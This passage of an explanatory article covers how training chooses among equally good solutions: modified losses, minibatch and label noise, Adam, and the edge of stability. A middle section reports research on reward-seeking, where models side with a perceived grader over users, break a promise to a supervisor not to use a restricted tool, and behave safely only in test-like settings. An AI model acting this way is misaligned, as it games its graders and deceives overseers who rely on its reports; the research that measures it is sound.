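| Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on the weights' square roots, starting at 0.1 each | (0.16, 2.42) | −2.11 |

Adam's rescaling cancels the factor of 2 between the two slopes, so both weights move equally. In the last row, the programmer writes each weight as the square of another number and trains those numbers in small steps. A weight then grows in proportion to its current size, so w₂'s early lead compounds. All four methods reduce the same loss to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the choice among such solutions "the question of selection".

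Designers can determine which weights gradient descent reaches by changing the loss. If they add a small penalty of 0.005(w₁² + w₂²), gradient descent ends at about (0.998, 1.996) from either starting point. The penalty is so weak that halving the distance along the line takes about 690 steps at η = 0.1. Designers can also add a second example, x = (2, −1) and y = 0, so that only (1, 2) fits both examples.

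### The boundary that gradient descent chooses

With cross-entropy, the loss can approach zero but never reach it. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using two measurements, and its training set is one cat at (2, 0) and one dog at (0, −1). The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "cat" if the result is positive. This is logistic regression, and the average loss is

L(w) = ½[ln(1 + exp(−2w₁)) + ln(1 + exp(−w₂))]

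Any two positive weights classify both animals correctly, and doubling them lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow as long as training continues. The ratio between the weights determines where the boundary between cats and dogs lies.

When both weights are zero, the two examples have equal errors, but the cat's measurement is twice as large, so w₁ grows twice as fast. The model soon becomes more confident about the cat, whose error shrinks roughly like exp(−2w₁), while the dog's shrinks like exp(−w₂). Most of the correction then comes from the dog, and w₂ overtakes w₁. The two errors balance when w₂ is about twice w₁. With a learning rate of 1, the ratio of w₂ to w₁ is 0.5 after one step, about 1.5 after 100, 1.7 after 10,000 and 1.8 after a million. The average loss has already fallen to about 0.013 by step 100, so the boundary keeps turning long after the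 loss curve has flattened.

At a ratio of 2, the boundary is 0.89 from both animals, whereas at a ratio of 0.5 it is only 0.45 from the dog. The boundary at a ratio of 2 is called the maximum-margin separator, because it is farther from its nearest example than any other boundary through the origin. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on logistic regression approaches this separator from any starting point if some boundary separates the classes. The approach is very slow, because the error in direction shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The logistic loss contains no term for the margin, unlike the support vector machine, an older method that maximises it explicitly.

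The starting point has a permanent effect with squared error but only a temporary one with logistic regression. Both results are for linear models, and neither carries over directly to a large network.

### What the dispute over AI risk needs from feedback

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. As long as the coin stays at the right end, the two strategies earn the same reward, just as (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8) have the same loss.

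In their 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a process can optimise for a target without producing a mind that wants it. Their main example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. Critics reply that training is far more controllable than evolution, because gradient descent calculates a correction for every weight while evolution depends on useful mutations arising. Some argue that the right comparison is selective breeding. Breeders chose which animals reproduced and in what conditions, much as developers choose the data and the reward, and they turned wolves into dogs that mostly get on well with people.

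Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the correction is precise, but they think this makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, they point out that everything natural selection encoded had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. They argue that a genome that small had no room for a complete guide to lying, so genes for real honesty and friendship were a simpler way to make an animal that looked like a good friend. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters on every batch and can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it depends less on that shortcut. This account of human prehistory is a conjecture, but it shows that per-parameter correction isn't automatically reassuring.

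The controllability argument depends not only on precise corrections but also on the loss registering an error whenever the model has the wrong motive, and feedback doesn't guarantee that. In the two-weight example, the correction to each weight is exact, yet 2w₁ − w₂ stays at its initial value. A more accurate gradient would not change that. The breeding comparison is more helpful here because it suggests that developers can add examples that separate the motives. If they move the coin around, running right stops working. But they have to think of the right examples and be able to recognise the right answers.

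Yudkowsky and Soares's basic point holds whenever more than one solution has zero error, whether or not training counts as feedback. Their pessimism is justified only if training also tends to end at the bad solutions. The minimum-norm and maximum-margin results are evidence against treating the outcome as random, because in both cases the algorithm selects a solution systematically, and a wide margin is usually desirable. To know whether training tends towards good motives or bad ones, we would need to know what it selects for when both earn the same reward.

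Extra examples are especially bad at ruling out reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. An agent that just runs right fails when the coin is moved, but an agent that pursues whatever the grader rewards will follow the coin anywhere. Where the grader scores correctly, a competent reward-seeker behaves just like a model with the intended goal, so there is no error to correct. Where the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeker scores higher than that model, and training favours it.

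### Theories of which motives spread

The wolves' legs got shorter when long legs came only with thick coats, because selection on one trait also changes any trait correlated with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces this effect with GRPO, which grades each answer against its group's average. In the paper's toy experiment, each action has a quality, which alone determines the reward, and a trait that does not affect the reward. Under the same reward function, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative.

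A model might get half its maths answers right and use bullet points in 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If training then raises its accuracy to 60% by making the right answers more frequent, bullet points go from 50% to 56% of all answers, although nobody rewarded them. A trait that appears in no answers can't spread this way. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives, since the reward function only evaluates those the model tries out.

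The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns this into a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads under GRPO:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here Δθ is the growth in the behaviour's log-weight per batch, π is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those answers, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour found in 40% of answers with an average advantage of 0.1 therefore grows as fast as one found in 4% with an average advantage of 1. The starting point matters, as it did on the line of zero-error weights, because a behaviour that is already common grows faster for the same average advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics".

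Some measurements support this formula. The Beam developers used the model as it stood before reinforcement learning to predict how much reward it would gain, and compared their predictions with the actual gains across 318 training runs. They found that a behaviour's starting frequency alone helped predict its later course, but that frequency and selective advantage together predicted it better. They then used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, including needless formatting. This is evidence for the controllability side, at least for behaviours that developers can see and count.

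Motives are harder to count. The March 2026 post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should take over. The model divides answers by whether the AI reasoned about reward while producing them. Within any one environment (one type of training task), reward-seeking spreads if it earns more reward than the habits specific to that environment. Both reward-seeking and these habits improve with use and can carry over to other environments.

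Local habits can dominate in a single environment just by improving quickly. An approach that carries over well between environments gets practice in all of them, so it can dominate when there are many, even if it was rare at first. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the outset, the more environments it needed to dominate, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This is the basis for the post's hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

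The hypothesis depends on the simulations' assumptions. They assumed that reward-seeking earns more on average than direct skill and carries over to other tasks at least as well. They also assumed that learning to do a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". A reader commented that arithmetic also carries over well, and it is not reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks should favour anything general, including the honest skills developers hope for.

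*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models. The theory also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. We still need measurements to know whether such a strategy appears in a given model.

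### Measuring reward-seeking

Good behaviour in tests can't show whether a model has good motives, because a reward-seeker would also behave well in a test it recognised. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and scores improved on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. The benefits extended beyond the training tasks, which is good news for controllability, but the higher scores could come from better motives or from a better sense of what graders like. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports a similar difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

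Direct evidence also shows that ordinary scores can miss the problem. In four controlled environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in test-like situations. In some cases the ordinary score held steady or improved while the shortcut spread.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They chose pairs of programming styles with nothing to choose between them, such as two ways of building a list in Python, the comprehension and the for-loop. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy got documents with those preferences swapped. The measure is

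grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

A model that always sides with the grader scores +100 percentage points, and one that always sides with users scores −100.

The documents need to give the grader and the users opposing preferences. In preliminary trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and started writing comprehensions. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds that the documents never showed AI models following the grader, because a model might have imitated them.

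Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose biases they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

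They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

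A further test replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
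| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents that said the grader rewards honesty made the late model keep its word. The other documents didn't make it dishonest, since it already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The widening gap is still strong evidence that beliefs about the grader had come to matter more.

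The result is weaker evidence about why the trend occurred. The trend comes from one company's training run, on coding tasks, and its strength varied between evaluations. The researchers also didn't compare runs that differed only in the variety of their tasks, so the result is consistent with the selection theories but doesn't test their prediction about variety. The measure also can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking has no special status within a larger family of motives that would all do well in training. For example, a model might pursue reward over a whole task or only the return credited to a single action.

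The one independent attempt at replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. It was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning always increases reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes an experiment that could show whether variety in the training environments is what matters. Researchers would train small models on larger and larger sets of environments and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting frequency as the sets grow.

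## Do finite steps and minibatch noise change the loss being minimised?

Like the starting point, step size and the random choice of minibatches can influence which of many equally good settings training reaches. Researchers describe these effects with a modified loss, which adds correction terms to the stated loss. They choose the terms so that gradient flow on the modified loss (the smooth path gradient descent follows as the learning rate goes to zero) matches the actual finite steps. If the model can't fit every example, the modified loss can have a different minimum from the stated loss.

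### Matching a smooth path to the steps

On the loss L = ½w², the slope at w is w. From w = 1, one step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 reaches 0.9, while gradient flow for the matching time of 0.1 reaches only 0.905. The flow slows as the slope gets gentler, whereas gradient descent uses the initial slope for the whole step.

Mathematicians use backward error analysis to study such discrepancies when they solve differential equations by computer. They look for a slightly different equation whose path goes through the computed steps, rather than measuring how far the steps stray from the original path. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied this technique to gradient descent.

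With one weight, the calculation is short. Suppose the weight follows the gradient flow of an unknown function M. After a time η it has reached

w − ηM′ + (η²/2)M″M′ + …

where M′ is the slope of M at the starting point and M″ is the curvature. The η² term is there because the slope changes along the way. Gradient descent lands on w − ηL′. To make the two agree, we can try M = L + ηR and keep everything up to η²:

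w − ηL′ − η²R′ + (η²/2)L″L′

The η² terms cancel if R′ = ½L″L′. The derivative of (L′)² is 2L′L″, so R must be ¼(L′)². The same argument works for any number of weights, and the modified loss is

L(w) + (η/4)|∇L(w)|²

One step of gradient descent with step size η differs from gradient flow on L by an amount proportional to η², but from gradient flow on the modified loss by an amount proportional only to η³.

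For L = ½w² and η = 0.1, the modified loss is 0.525w². Starting from w = 1, the weight after ten steps, or the equivalent time, is:

| Path | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.3487 |
| Gradient flow on L | 0.3679 |
| Gradient flow on the modified loss | 0.3499 |

The correction removes more than 90% of the discrepancy, and terms with higher powers of η account for the rest. (The method needs fairly small steps. As Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, points out, flows of this kind miss the oscillations that large steps cause.)

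The added term penalises large gradients. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of L is still a minimum of the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin stress that the penalty does not help gradient descent escape from a poor local minimum. But it does change the path gradient descent takes, which can change the minimum it reaches when there are many.

Finite steps change where training ends in the earlier network with two weights in series, whose output ab should be 1. From a = 2 and b = 0.1, training ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49 with a very small learning rate, and near a = 2.00 and b = 0.50 with η = 0.3. If e is the current error, 1 − ab, a step adds ηeb to a and ηea to b. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²e², whereas gradient flow leaves it unchanged, so finite steps bring the two weights closer in size for as long as there is an error.

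Both end points have zero loss, but they differ in sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. The sharpness at a minimum of this model is a² + b², which is 4.46 for the small learning rate and 4.25 for the large one. The modified loss accounts for the difference because its added term, (η/4)(a² + b²)e², is smaller when a² + b² is smaller. Barrett and Dherin ran the same model from other starting points and also found that larger learning rates led to flatter minima. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, larger learning rates went with gentler slopes around the final weights and higher accuracy on new digits.

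### How shuffling moves the minimum

That derivation assumes that every step uses all the data. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended it to minibatches in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They considered the usual procedure, in which the program shuffles the training set, divides it into m minibatches and uses each one once per pass.

Within a pass, each minibatch's step slightly changes the gradients that later minibatches produce. Averaged over all possible orders, each minibatch comes before each of the others half the time. The smooth flow on L has the same interactions and one more, because each minibatch's gradient also changes in response to its own step. In SGD that can't happen, since the program uses each minibatch only once per pass. Correcting for the missing interaction gives the modified loss

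L(w) + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ_k |g_k|²

where g_k is the gradient on minibatch k. This describes the average of SGD over all orders, not any single run.

The mean of the squared gradients is the square of the mean gradient plus the variance. The penalty is therefore the earlier term, (η/4)|∇L|², plus η/4 times the average squared size of the gradient noise. The noise term is inversely proportional to the minibatch size B. When it dominates, the strength of the penalty depends on η/B, so doubling both the learning rate and the minibatch size doesn't change it. Engineers already used this scaling as a rule of thumb. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, runs with the same η/B reached similar test accuracy unless the minibatches were very large.

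This penalty can move the minimum, unlike the full-batch one. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two training examples with losses (3/2)(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0.5, where the slopes, −1.5 and +1.5, cancel. If w rises a little, the first slope shrinks in magnitude three times as fast as the second grows, so the mean squared slope falls. The modified loss is therefore lowest slightly above 0.5, at w = (1 + 2η)/(2 + 2.5η).

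We can check this against SGD with one example per step. With η = 0.1, a pass changes w to 0.63w + 0.17 if the first example comes first and to 0.63w + 0.23 if the second does. If both orders are equally likely, the average weight at the start of a pass settles at 0.2/0.37, or about 0.5405.

| Learning rate | Minimum of L | Minimum of the modified loss | Average weight under shuffled SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
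| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5333 | 0.5405 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5037 | 0.5038 |

Finite steps and minibatch noise shift the resting point by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate η, so gradually lowering η towards zero makes the shift disappear. The software fault that added 0.4 to every gradient also moved the resting point, but by the same distance at any learning rate.

The weight also jitters from pass to pass. At η = 0.1, the standard deviation of the jitter is 0.039, about the same as the shift. At η = 0.01, it is only 0.0011, while the shift is 0.0038. As the steps get smaller, the jitter shrinks faster than the shift, so the modified loss becomes a clearly better description of where the weight is than imprecise minimisation of L.

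However, the shift depends on the shuffling, so in this problem the order of the data determines whether SGD has a different effective objective. If the program picks one of the two examples independently at every step, the average weight is exactly 0.5 at either learning rate, although the jitter is more than six times as wide at η = 0.1. In a shuffled pass, the errors aren't independent, because whichever example comes first, the other must come second.

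### When the model can fit every example

If we change the second example's loss to ½(w − 1)², both losses have zero slope at w = 1. The mean squared gradient is then zero, its lowest possible value. L and the penalty are both lowest at w = 1, so their sum is too, whatever the learning rate.

The same is true of any network that can fit its whole training set exactly. At an exact fit, no minibatch produces a correction, so the order of the minibatches can't matter either. The minimum moves only when examples conflict and the best available weights are a compromise between them. When an exact fit is possible, finite steps and minibatches can still influence which of the many zero-loss settings training reaches, as with a and b, but they don't raise the stated loss in exchange for something else.

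### Adding the penalty by hand

Large learning rates often produce networks that do better on new data, even when small learning rates reach a lower training loss. If the hidden penalty is the reason, adding it to the loss and training with small steps should work just as well. Smith and colleagues tested this by training a Wide-ResNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. They added the penalty with a strength λ in place of η and fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002.

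The regularised network became significantly more accurate on test pictures late in training. The best penalty strength was λ = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), which was also the best learning rate without the penalty. The penalty also removed most of the advantage of large steps. Without it, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy, but the two were equal once the penalty was added.

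The match was less close on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the best λ was eight times the best learning rate. But a λ of twice the best learning rate gave accuracy very similar to that achieved with the best learning rate itself. Barrett and Dherin had earlier added the full-batch penalty to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and improved its test accuracy by more than 12%.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues separated the effect of step length from that of minibatch randomness, which many researchers had credited with the benefit. They replaced each large step with several small steps on the same minibatch. To a first approximation, this preserves the total movement and its randomness, but according to the modified loss it divides the penalty by the number of steps. The best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with 16, even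 though the second network received 16 times as many updates.

These results support the idea that a penalty on minibatch gradients helps, but they don't show that the modified loss accurately describes the path of training. The derivation assumes that η times the number of minibatches is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 1,560 minibatches of 32, so at the best learning rate the product is about 24. Even in the two-example problem with η = 0.1, where the product was only 0.2, the formula missed almost a fifth of the shift. The exact agreement between λ and η on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly luck.

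### Momentum and Adam

Momentum repeats a fraction β of the previous step, so each update includes gradients from places the weights have already left. On the way down into a valley, those older gradients are steeper than the current one and carry the weights further. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, give the correction that earlier researchers had found for full-batch training. Written as a modified loss, it is

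L(w) + η(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)²) · |∇L(w)|²

Momentum also speeds up training by a factor of 1/(1 − β), so the fair comparison is with plain gradient descent at the higher learning rate η/(1 − β). Even then, momentum's penalty is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as strong, or 19 times for β = 0.9. On L = ½w² with β = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the weight eventually shrinks by 1.11% per step. Gradient flow at ten times the speed gives 1.00% on L and 1.09% on the modified loss.

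*How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025) gives a general method for algorithms that use past gradients, which replaces those gradients with the current one and calculates the correction needed to compensate. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the calculation for momentum to any desired precision. With full batches, the result is roughly plain gradient descent on a modified loss.

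Adam has two memories. One, with decay rate β₁, averages recent gradients as momentum does. The other, with decay rate β₂, averages their squares, and Adam divides by the square root of that average. On the way down into a valley, the second memory still contains the larger slopes from higher up, so Adam divides by too large a number and takes shorter steps. The two memories therefore work against each other. For full-batch Adam in the usual conditions, Cattaneo and colleagues find that they combine into

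L(w) + (η/2) · [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] · |∇L(w)|₁

where |∇L|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. With Adam's original settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1999, so the correction is −990η|∇L|₁. The minus sign means that this term favours steep places instead of penalising them. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for large language models, the correction is only −10η|∇L|₁, and if the two decay rates are equal it disappears. (Adam also divides each slope of this function by the size of the matching slope of L, so its path isn't a true gradient flow.)

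In full-batch experiments on CIFAR-10 with several types of network, test accuracy was worse the more strongly the formula favoured steep places. But engineers rarely train with full batches, and minibatch noise can reverse the trend. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) repeats the calculation for shuffled minibatches. It compares the batch size with a noise scale, the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared size of the full gradient. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ weakens the preference for flat regions when batches are much larger than twice the noise scale, and strengthens it when they are much smaller.

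Cattaneo and Shigida make several simplifications and claim only to predict the direction of the effect. They found the predicted reversal in a small language model trained until it overfitted, and in a 280-million-parameter model that saw each piece of text only once. So we can't say whether Adam favours flat or sharp regions without knowing the batch size.

### Noise in the labels

When the weights fit every example, minibatch noise vanishes and SGD stops. Some engineers keep the noise going by changing the labels slightly at random before each step. The labels are still right on average, but the noise can do more than make the weights jitter.

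The two-weight network shows why it does more. Suppose training has reached a = 2 and b = 0.5, where the output is exactly 1, and the target now switches at random between 1.1 and 0.9. Each step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², but e, the difference between the noisy target and the output, now never settles at zero. Positive and negative errors largely cancel in their effect on the output, but both shrink a² − b², because the error enters as a square. With η = 0.1, a² − b² shrinks by slightly more than 0.01% per step and halves in roughly 6,000 steps. The weights move slowly along the curve ab = 1 until they reach a = b = 1, where a² + b² has fallen from 4.25 to 2, its lowest value on the curve.

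Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove a general version. If the noise has standard deviation σ, SGD behaves like gradient descent on L + λR, plus jitter, with

λ = ησ²/B

For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. In the two-weight network, that sum is a² + b² at a minimum, which gives the drift just calculated. At larger learning rates, R penalises the largest curvatures more heavily, which speeds up the initial drift in our example by about 27%. Momentum multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), which is ten for β = 0.9.

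Damian and colleagues credit Blanc and colleagues with first showing that label noise pushes SGD away from a zero-loss setting unless R is already stationary there. That proof covered only movements too small to affect a model's predictions. Damian and colleagues follow training until it nears a stationary point of L + λR, which need not be the flattest minimum overall. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that training reaches the lowest sum of curvatures among all zero-loss settings, for networks that satisfy certain conditions.

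Damian and colleagues also tested whether label noise could improve badly trained networks. They prepared two image classifiers that fitted all their CIFAR-10 training pictures but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. They produced the worse one by first training it to memorise random labels. Ordinary SGD would have left both as they were, because every gradient was zero or nearly zero. When they continued training and flipped a fifth of the labels at random, the first classifier became as accurate as a network trained normally from scratch, and the second came within 1% of that. The sum of curvatures fell as accuracy rose.

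*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports a similar contrast on a simpler problem, where minibatch SGD without label noise had a much larger test loss.

Flatness itself doesn't make a network better, though. The two-weight network gives the same output for every input with a = 2 and b = 0.5 as with a = b = 1, but the loss is more than twice as sharp at the first setting. Flatter settings can help only if they change the network's outputs on new data, as they evidently did for the image classifiers. The result is also specific to label noise. With other kinds of noise, the penalty can change as the weights move, so training may not minimise any fixed function.

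### The entropic loss

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, use a similar modified loss to explain a wider range of behaviour. They calculate the correction for each possible minibatch and average the results, which gives what they call the entropic loss:

L(w) + (η/4) · E|g|²

Here E|g|² is the average squared size of a minibatch gradient. The name comes from physics, where an entropic force arises from random motion rather than from a difference in energy.

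Networks often have symmetries that let the weights change without changing the stated loss, such as doubling a and halving b. The entropic term does change, because the new weights give different gradients even though they give the same output. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if a network has this kind of symmetry between layers and is trained without weight decay, all the layers have the same average squared gradient at any minimum of the entropic loss. In the two-weight network with noisy labels, this happens when a² = b².

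They also conclude that SGD has "no inherent preference for flatter minima". Consider a network with two layers of weights that must copy two numbers from input to output, where the labels are noisier for one number than for the other. With noise variances of 1.96 and 0.04, the sum of curvatures at the minimum of the entropic loss is about 1.8 times the lowest sum among solutions with the same stated loss. If both variances are 1, the two sums are equal. The drift towards flatness in the two-weight network therefore doesn't carry over to every problem with noisy labels.

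In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether the entropic loss can predict which solution SGD reaches. Their network also had to copy its input. Each layer adds a correction to what it receives, so the obvious solution is to set every weight to zero, which passes the input through unchanged. But the first layer can also stretch or rotate the input if the second layer undoes the change, and all these solutions have the same stated loss.

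With one number to copy, the task is the same as in the two-weight network, and SGD drifted along the curve of solutions to one of the two points that the entropic loss predicts. With several numbers and unequal noise, the entropic loss predicts that the first layer will multiply each number by the fourth root of its noise variance, up to a rotation. In the example with variances of 1.96 and 0.04, it would multiply the noisier number by 1.18 and the other by 0.45.

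Arditi and colleagues trained networks on 16 numbers at a time, and the stretching they measured closely followed the fourth-root rule. A penalty on large weights pulled the factors towards 1 but did not lead training to the obvious solution. In a three-layer network, the uneven stretching appeared only in the first and last layers, again as predicted.

They then changed only how the program stores the weights, writing each layer's weight matrix as the product of two matrices. The network could still compute the same functions, and each function had the same stated loss as before. This time the weights collapsed to zero, even without a penalty on large weights. The entropic loss predicts this collapse because each of the two matrices multiplies the other's gradient, so the gradient noise vanishes only when both are zero. Two programs with the same stated loss and the same possible functions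 can therefore have different effective objectives.

The tests use small, mostly linear networks with fresh data at every step and a constant learning rate. Arditi and colleagues don't prove that SGD reaches the minimum of the entropic loss, and they found mismatches when the inputs and the noise varied along different directions. They say it isn't yet clear in general when the prediction works.

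In the problem with two conflicting examples, when the program draws examples independently and η = 0.1, the entropic loss has its minimum at 0.5333, but SGD's average weight is exactly 0.5. Averaging the corrections for individual minibatches does not, in general, give the right correction for the average path. The entropic loss does predict the right drift along the curve of solutions in the two-weight network with label noise, because the entropic term equals Damian and colleagues' penalty when learning rates are small. The evidence therefore supports using the entropic loss to predict which of several equally good solutions SGD reaches more than it supports replacing the stated loss with it everywhere.

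## Does training regulate a quantity that nobody wrote into the loss?

The modified loss describes gradient descent as a smooth path, which is accurate only when the steps are fairly small. At the learning rates engineers normally use, full-batch gradient descent tends to leave any smooth path partway through training and start bouncing from side to side. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness, or largest curvature, then stays close to 2/η. Sharpness does not appear in the loss, and ordinary training programs never calculate it.

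### Sharpness rises to a limit

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges if the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature, exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. Cohen and Kaur's team measured the sharpness during training and found that it usually keeps rising, which they called progressive sharpening. In one image classifier, trained with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

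Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, it typically drops near the end of training, because the loss curves very little once the network assigns high probability to the right answers. The rise itself is still largely unexplained.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a small Vision Transformer, an image classifier with an architecture like a language model's, on a subset of the CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate η was 0.01, so the sharpness limit of 2/η was 200. The sharpness reached this limit around step 2,900. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time, until the loss started to rise.

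The sharpness suddenly fell below 200 and the jumps shrank, whereas on a quadratic loss the jumps would have kept growing. The sharpness then rose to 200 again, and similar episodes followed for the rest of training. The loss went up and down over short periods but fell in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability.

### How bouncing lowers the sharpness

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, reproduces this behaviour with only two weights, x and y. In one version, the loss is

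L(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y)

When y is positive, the loss has a valley along the line x = 0, and its floor slopes gently down towards larger y. The curvature across the valley at x = 0 is y, so moving down the valley makes the walls steeper and increases the sharpness. With η = 0.3, the limit is 2/0.3, or about 6.67.

Near the floor, each step multiplies x by roughly 1 − 0.3y. At y = 6.5 the factor is −0.95, so the weight bounces from wall to wall but gets closer to the floor. At y = 7 it is −1.1, and each bounce is 10% larger than the last. Meanwhile, y changes by 0.003 − 0.15x² per step:

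| Distance from the floor, \|x\| | Change in y per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.003 |
| 0.05 | +0.0026 |
| 0.14 | about 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.0105 |

Large bounces push y down because the valley wall is about ½yx² high at a distance x from the floor, so gradient descent can lower the loss by moving to where the walls are less steep. The push on y depends on x², so it has the same direction on both walls and adds up over successive bounces, while the jumps in x mostly cancel.

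This produces a cycle. Once y passes 6.67, the bounces grow, and when they exceed about 0.14, y starts to fall. When y drops below 6.67, the bounces shrink, and the slope of the floor raises y again. In this example, each cycle is weaker than the last, and the weights end up bouncing steadily about 0.14 to either side with a sharpness of about 6.67.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same mechanism works in networks with many weights. Suppose the weights are a distance x from a central point w, along the direction of greatest curvature, u. If S is the sharpness at w, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

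∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second causes the bouncing, since it changes sign whenever x does. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and a step against it lowers the sharpness. A quadratic loss has no third derivatives, so its sharpness stays fixed, and once the bouncing starts to grow, nothing stops it.

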